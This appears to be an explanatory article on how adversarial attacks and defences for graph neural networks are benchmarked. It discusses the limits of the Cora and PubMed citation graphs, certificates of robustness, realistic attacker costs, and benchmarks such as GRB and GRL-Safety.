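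Researchers could check a sample of papers from the text versions of Cora and PubMed by showing people each abstract with its original or altered citations and asking for the paper's topic. If the answers stayed the same when only the citations changed, the original labels would be safe to use when testing attacks on links. Repeating the test with rewritten abstracts would show how often an attack on text changes the topic readers assign.

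## The case for and against comparing methods on these datasets

The main argument for testing attacks and defences on Cora and PubMed is that they are small enough for thorough tests. The main argument against it is that the results may not carry over to graphs that people have a reason to attack. The ogbn-products graph is more like a commercial graph, but most of the thorough tests cannot run on it.

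### What small graphs make possible

At the speeds that Ngo and colleagues measured, using Nettack to make one change for each of 1,000 targets would take about seven minutes on Cora and two weeks on ogbn-arxiv. Using 1,000 random targets instead of 50 reduces the standard error of a 50% success rate from about 7 percentage points to 1.6. On Cora, a researcher could repeat the whole attack on 100 splits in about half a day, not counting model training.

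Small datasets are especially useful for adaptive attacks, because someone has to design, debug and tune a new attack for each defence. The direct attack on the Soft Median defence, for example, could run on Cora ML but not on ogbn-products.

Shared reference results also help researchers catch mistakes in their code. If a GCN scores 70% on the standard split of Cora, the code almost certainly has a bug, because so many people have obtained about 81%. Published results under attack are less useful for this, since papers differ in the version of the dataset, the split and the attack budget.

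### Certificates

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) stress in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that a failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. A certificate rules out every attack within its budget. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) introduced the first certificates for graph networks, which covered changes to node features. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) then introduced the first certificates for changes to links.

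Exact methods determine with certainty whether any allowed attack could change the prediction for one node. Liu and colleagues write the attacker's options and the network's computations as a system of constraints, and a solver searches for an option that lets another class score at least as high as the predicted one. If there is none, the prediction is safe. In one test on three-layer GNNs similar to GraphSAGE, where the attacker could delete up to two links, the solver finished every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer.

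Insertions are harder, because a typical paper in Cora has about four links that could be deleted but could gain a link to any of 2,700 others. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed insertions only from a small sample of candidate links. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes a faster method, which decides the candidate links one at a time and abandons a branch once bounds on the scores settle the outcome. In the worst case, the number of branches still doubles with each candidate, so 20 candidates could require about a million. Verifying one prediction can also involve much of the graph, initially about half of Cora's nodes on average with the method in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024).

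Randomized smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues used for their certificates, avoids this search. It needs only a model's predictions, so it works with any model, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain. Suppose a program makes many copies of a graph, deletes each link in each copy with a probability of 90%, and lets the model vote on the node's class once per copy. If an attacker inserts $r$ false links, a copy loses all of them with probability $0.9^r$, and such copies are distributed exactly like copies of the clean graph. A class that had a share $v$ of the votes on the clean graph therefore keeps at least $0.9^r v$. With $v = 0.8$, four insertions cannot overturn the majority, but five might:

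$$0.9^4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.52, \qquad 0.9^5 \times 0.8 \approx 0.47.$$

With a deletion probability of 50%, the guaranteed share after one insertion would be 0.4, so there would be no certificate. But deleting 90% of the links also removes most of the genuine information. *AuditVotes* (2025) tries to improve this trade-off between accuracy and provable robustness. The program can only estimate $v$ from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty.

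Computing time also rises quickly with graph size. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) certifies many nodes together, which gives stronger results because a global attacker must choose a single altered graph for all of them. On average, one certificate took 2 seconds on Cora and 336 seconds on PubMed, about 170 times as long for seven times as many nodes.

### Certificates against poisoning

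A poisoning attack changes the trained model itself, so a certificate has to cover every model that could result. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this by dividing a graph's links into hundreds of groups, training a separate GNN on each, and combining their predictions by vote. An inserted or deleted link affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If 600 of 800 GNNs predict one class and 150 predict another, the lead is 450 votes. Each inserted or deleted link can reduce that lead by at most two, so 224 of them cannot overturn the result.

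These certificates against changed links can be computed for PubMed, but they require too much computation for ogbn-arxiv. A similar method, which divides the training labels instead of the links, certifies predictions on ogbn-arxiv against false labels, though that dataset is still far smaller than ogbn-products.

Gosch and colleagues point out that a certificate against link changes is trivial if it guarantees lower accuracy than an MLP achieves. Their MLP, with eight hidden units, scored 73.1% on PubMed with 5,915 training labels, and their voting GNNs typically scored between 70% and 80% before any attack. The tuned MLP of Katsman and colleagues scored 86.8%. If that MLP can reach a similar score with 5,915 labels, most of the certificates on PubMed are trivial by this standard.

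It is also unclear how much these GNNs still use the original links. With 800 groups, each GNN receives about ten of the 7,981 links in Cora ML. Gosch and colleagues make up for this by adding artificial links between papers that a first model assigns to the same class. A GNN that received only artificial links, chosen from features and labels, would be immune to link changes without any certificate and would be a fairer baseline than an MLP without artificial links. A guarantee for 224 changes also covers graphs in which the attacker has replaced every link of a paper, so some certified predictions may be over-robust in the sense of the previous section.

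An MLP is not immune to false training labels. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), the MLP was less robust to them than the GNNs, whose predictions also draw on a node's neighbours. According to Gosch and colleagues, the paper's certification method works only for infinitely wide networks and at most 100 to 200 training labels, so even the full Cora ML with their split is too large for it.

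### Failing and passing on Cora

If a paper claims that its defence protects GNNs on homophilous graphs in general, a single successful attack on Cora within the paper's allowed budget refutes the claim. Passing every test on Cora does not confirm it, because the claim also covers graphs with other densities, features and patterns of links. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, for example, GNNGuard outperformed GraphSAGE on the citation graphs but not on the other graphs.

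The attacks tried on Cora are also only some of the possible ones. A certificate can cover every possible attack within one budget on one trained model, but it does not apply to other graphs, however large the budget is.

This makes Cora attractive as a first filter. Researchers can test new defences there and run more demanding experiments only on those that succeed. However, screening on Cora could rule out a defence that would have suited ogbn-products. A defence that takes a robust average of a node's neighbours cannot do much for a paper with one genuine link and two false ones, but it might protect a product with 50 genuine links well.

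When a method fails on Cora, the result refutes only the version tested. In experiments by Lei and colleagues, GNNGuard withstood changed links on Cora much better with RoBERTa vectors than with the standard word indicators. A researcher who used only the word indicators would have had good reason to reject that version of GNNGuard, but not the idea of filtering links between dissimilar nodes.

### Overuse

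When many people test methods on the same nodes, some methods will look good by luck. Suppose researchers test 20 defences, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,000 nodes, giving a standard error of 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would on average score about 2.4 points above its true accuracy. Real models tend to fail on the same nodes, which reduces this effect. But researchers also try many settings for each model, which increases the effect if they use the test results to choose among them.

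New splits reduce this kind of luck, but they do not help when a method's design relies on properties of the dataset. Gosch and colleagues' artificial links join papers of the same predicted class, which makes sense only if linked papers usually share a class. They acknowledge that this limits the method on heterophilous graphs. A designer who tested only on citation networks would have little reason to notice such a limit.

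The wider literature has the same bias. *GraphLand* (Bazhenov, 2024) complains that popular benchmarks cover surprisingly few domains and that researchers often evaluate GNNs on just a few academic citation networks.

### What real attackers can change

A budget that counts links treats every change as equally easy. In a citation network, the author of a new paper can cite anything, but cannot delete a citation between two papers by other people. On a shopping site, a seller who wants a false link between two products has to get customers to buy both. A more realistic budget would give each possible change $(i,j)$ a cost $c_{ij}$ and limit the total:

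$$\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{changed}} c_{ij} \le C.$$

Links that the attacker cannot change would have an infinite cost. The usual budget is the special case in which every change has a cost of one. Two defences could rank differently under other costs. For instance, a filter for dissimilar links forces the attacker to imitate the target's neighbours, which is easy if profiles can be edited at will but hard if they take years of ordinary activity to build. On a platform that moderates its users, the attacker may also lose the account after a failed attempt.

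Tests on fraud datasets come somewhat closer to such attackers. Liu and colleagues examined 1,000 randomly chosen nodes from each of two fraud graphs, one from Amazon and one from Yelp. One Amazon feature is username length, which is easy to change. Letting it vary from 1 to 10 was enough to alter the predictions for 29.1% of the nodes when the GNN averaged over neighbours. In one case, either a different username length or a single added link made a fraudulent account look legitimate.

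The 29.1% counts changes in both directions, but a fraudster usually gains only when a fraudulent account passes as honest. The figure is therefore not the share of fraudsters who could escape detection. The result still shows a weakness that a test on Cora could not reveal, because Cora has no feature that its owner can edit so freely.

In other applications, false links are not the main concern. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) studies GNNs that predict the flow of electricity in standard test grids of up to 118 nodes. Errors in measured values are more plausible there than an invented power line, so the study varies the features of nodes and lines. Making small changes to line features as well as node features had a minimal effect on the share of outputs that it could prove safe. Like the fraud experiments, this test used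 research data, not a live system, where operators might notice an attack and respond.

### The wider complaint about graph benchmarks

In *Position*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) argue that graph learning will lose relevance because of poor benchmarks. They believe that the field lacks datasets with important applications, that links in popular datasets often do not help with the task, and that researchers compare methods carelessly. They also blame these problems for the lack of general-purpose graph models comparable to large language models.

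Their experiments support parts of this argument, though none uses Cora, PubMed or ogbn-products. In one, they replaced the chemical bonds in three molecule datasets with a fixed pattern of links unrelated to the molecules. The GNNs did at least as well with these links as with the bonds in five of nine comparisons. In another, they enlarged and retuned an old GNN on a dataset of molecular properties. Its error fell from 0.120 to 0.091, close to those of newer models (0.083 to 0.091), which had seemed far better.

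A third experiment used the datasets that replaced Squirrel and Chameleon. Platonov and colleagues had added extra layers to the ordinary GNNs they tested on those datasets. Without these layers and some smaller modifications, the GCN's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 44.4% on roman-empire and from 48.7% to 44.3% on amazon-ratings. Anyone who compares a defence with a GCN on these graphs therefore has to specify which version of the GCN they used.

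None of the experiments includes an attack, and the points about molecules and general-purpose models concern clean performance. But the criticism of careless comparisons and the advice to report a baseline that ignores links also apply to robustness. A poorly tuned attack can make a new defence look better than it is, just as a poorly tuned baseline can with a new model.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use citation networks as an example of graphs whose links are natural but may not predict the label, and suggest that text similarity might predict a paper's category better. Katsman and colleagues' results largely support this for PubMed when many papers are labeled. However, Shchur and colleagues found that links were the better predictor on Cora when few papers are labeled.

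Ritzert has since measured how often several of these complaints apply across hundreds of papers. The position paper also acknowledges that a neighbouring field, geometric deep learning, is doing well. That field models objects such as proteins in three dimensions, and the paper attributes its success partly to benchmarks that use real-world data.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) made the first large attempt to standardize tests of robustness. They argue that attackers can rarely edit existing nodes but can often create new ones, such as accounts on a social network. In one of the benchmark's two scenarios, the attacker therefore adds nodes and may not alter the original graph. This scenario limits the number of new nodes, the number of links each one has and the range of its features. The other scenario allows changes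 to existing links.

In both scenarios, the model trains on a trusted graph that excludes the test nodes, and the attack comes after training. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels but not the model. This setup prevents a defender from simply memorizing the clean graph.

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has five datasets, including Cora but not PubMed or ogbn-products. Its version of Cora builds on the cleaned dataset of Zou and colleagues. Test nodes come in three levels by how hard they are to attack, and the "easy" ones have few links. To form the levels, Zheng and colleagues removed the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, divided the rest into three equal groups by number of links, and drew test nodes from each.

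| Dataset | Content | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grb-cora | Citations | 2,680 | 5,148 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| grb-citeseer | Citations | 3,191 | 4,172 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| grb-flickr | Online images | 89,250 | 449,878 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| grb-reddit | Online posts | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 29.2 | 68.4 | 151.0 |
| grb-aminer | Citations | 659,574 | 2,878,577 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 13.3 |

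The difficulty level makes a large difference. On grb-aminer, the strongest attack lowered the accuracy of the graph attention network GAT from 59.9% to 42.4% on easy nodes, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on hard nodes. But the labels "easy" and "hard" are relative to each dataset. An easy node in grb-reddit has far more links than a hard one in grb-cora.

The ranking of models differed between the five datasets, and Zheng and colleagues advise against judging a model's robustness without considering the data. This is direct evidence that the top-ranked model on Cora may not rank first on other datasets.

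The most successful defence on grb-aminer was adversarial training, in which the model sees attacked graphs while it learns. GAT trained this way lost only 0.1 points on easy nodes. But the attackers did not know the model and designed their changes against a stand-in, so the small loss may only mean that the changes transferred badly. Zheng and colleagues reason that testing each defence against several attacks will favour methods that work in general. Such testing still does not replace an attack designed against the defence itself.

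The benchmark's summary score also understates the effect of the strongest attack. It sorts a model's results from lowest to highest accuracy and gives the $i$-th result a weight proportional to $1/i^2$. On grb-aminer, with five attacks and one test without an attack, the strongest attack received 67% of the weight. The undefended GAT scored 47.5% on easy nodes, although one attack had reduced its accuracy to 42.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to a user who expects a competent attacker.

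### Random damage on many graphs

A more recent benchmark, GRL-Safety, covers many more graphs but explicitly excludes adaptive attacks. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods on 25 text-attributed graphs from areas such as citations, shopping, recommendation and chemistry. It tests how the methods handle random damage to links and features, shifts between training and test data, and rare classes. It also tests their fairness and the quality of their explanations.

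For PubMed and three other graphs, the study reports results under the heaviest damage, which was either random deletion of half the links or strong random noise in the features. GAT was 76.6% accurate on PubMed with half the links missing and 77.2% accurate with noisy features. OFA, a general-purpose model pretrained on several graphs, scored 69.1% and 62.3%. Across the four graphs, deleting half the links lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points for GAT, 5.9 for OFA and 9.6 for DeepWalk, which uses only links.

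Random deletion is a mild test on a homophilous graph because it adds no misleading links. GAT's small loss under deletion is therefore no evidence that it would withstand Nettack or PR-BCD.

The tests on poorly connected nodes are more informative about Cora. Guo and colleagues trained the models on the 60% of nodes with the most links and tested them on the 20% with the fewest. The GraphLLM LLaGA was less accurate on these papers than on well-connected ones, by 7.8 points on Cora (76.6% against 84.4%) and 5.2 points on PubMed (81.7% against 86.9%). Papers with few links were thus harder to classify even without an attack. Their accuracy after an attack therefore overstates the damage unless it is compared with the accuracy for the same group before the attack.

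Guo and colleagues used nine graphs for pretraining, including Cora and PubMed, so LLaGA, OFA and the other pretrained methods had already been trained on both. Results on these two graphs therefore do not measure how such models handle unfamiliar data. Graphs outside the pretraining collection are better suited to measuring that.

### Industrial datasets without attacks

GraphLand addresses the narrow range of domains most directly. Its 14 datasets come from different industrial applications and vary in size, structure and features. Bazhenov reports that gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small decision trees, are sometimes very strong baselines when given additional features computed from the graph.

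Such trees would usefully complicate a test of robustness. False links can affect them, unlike an MLP, because a false link changes the features computed from the graph. But they have no gradient for an attack such as PR-BCD to follow, so an attacker would have to use a stand-in model or a search that needs only predictions, like the evolutionary attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

GraphBench, which Timo Stoll and colleagues released in 2025, is another recent suite for graph learning in general. It shares at least three authors with the position paper. Ritzert notes that it includes suggestions for tuning baselines, which could help with the careless comparisons that paper describes but would not by themselves make the attacks stronger.

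The recent robustness comparisons by Ngo, Lei and Guo and their colleagues use neither suite. Running an existing attack on an industrial graph would improve the choice of data, but the attacker's abilities would be just as arbitrary. The dataset would also need to record which links and features an outsider can change, and how difficult or expensive each change is. The fraud experiment with usernames suggests how much that record matters. The attack used a single feature, and it was a realistic test only because anyone can choose a username.
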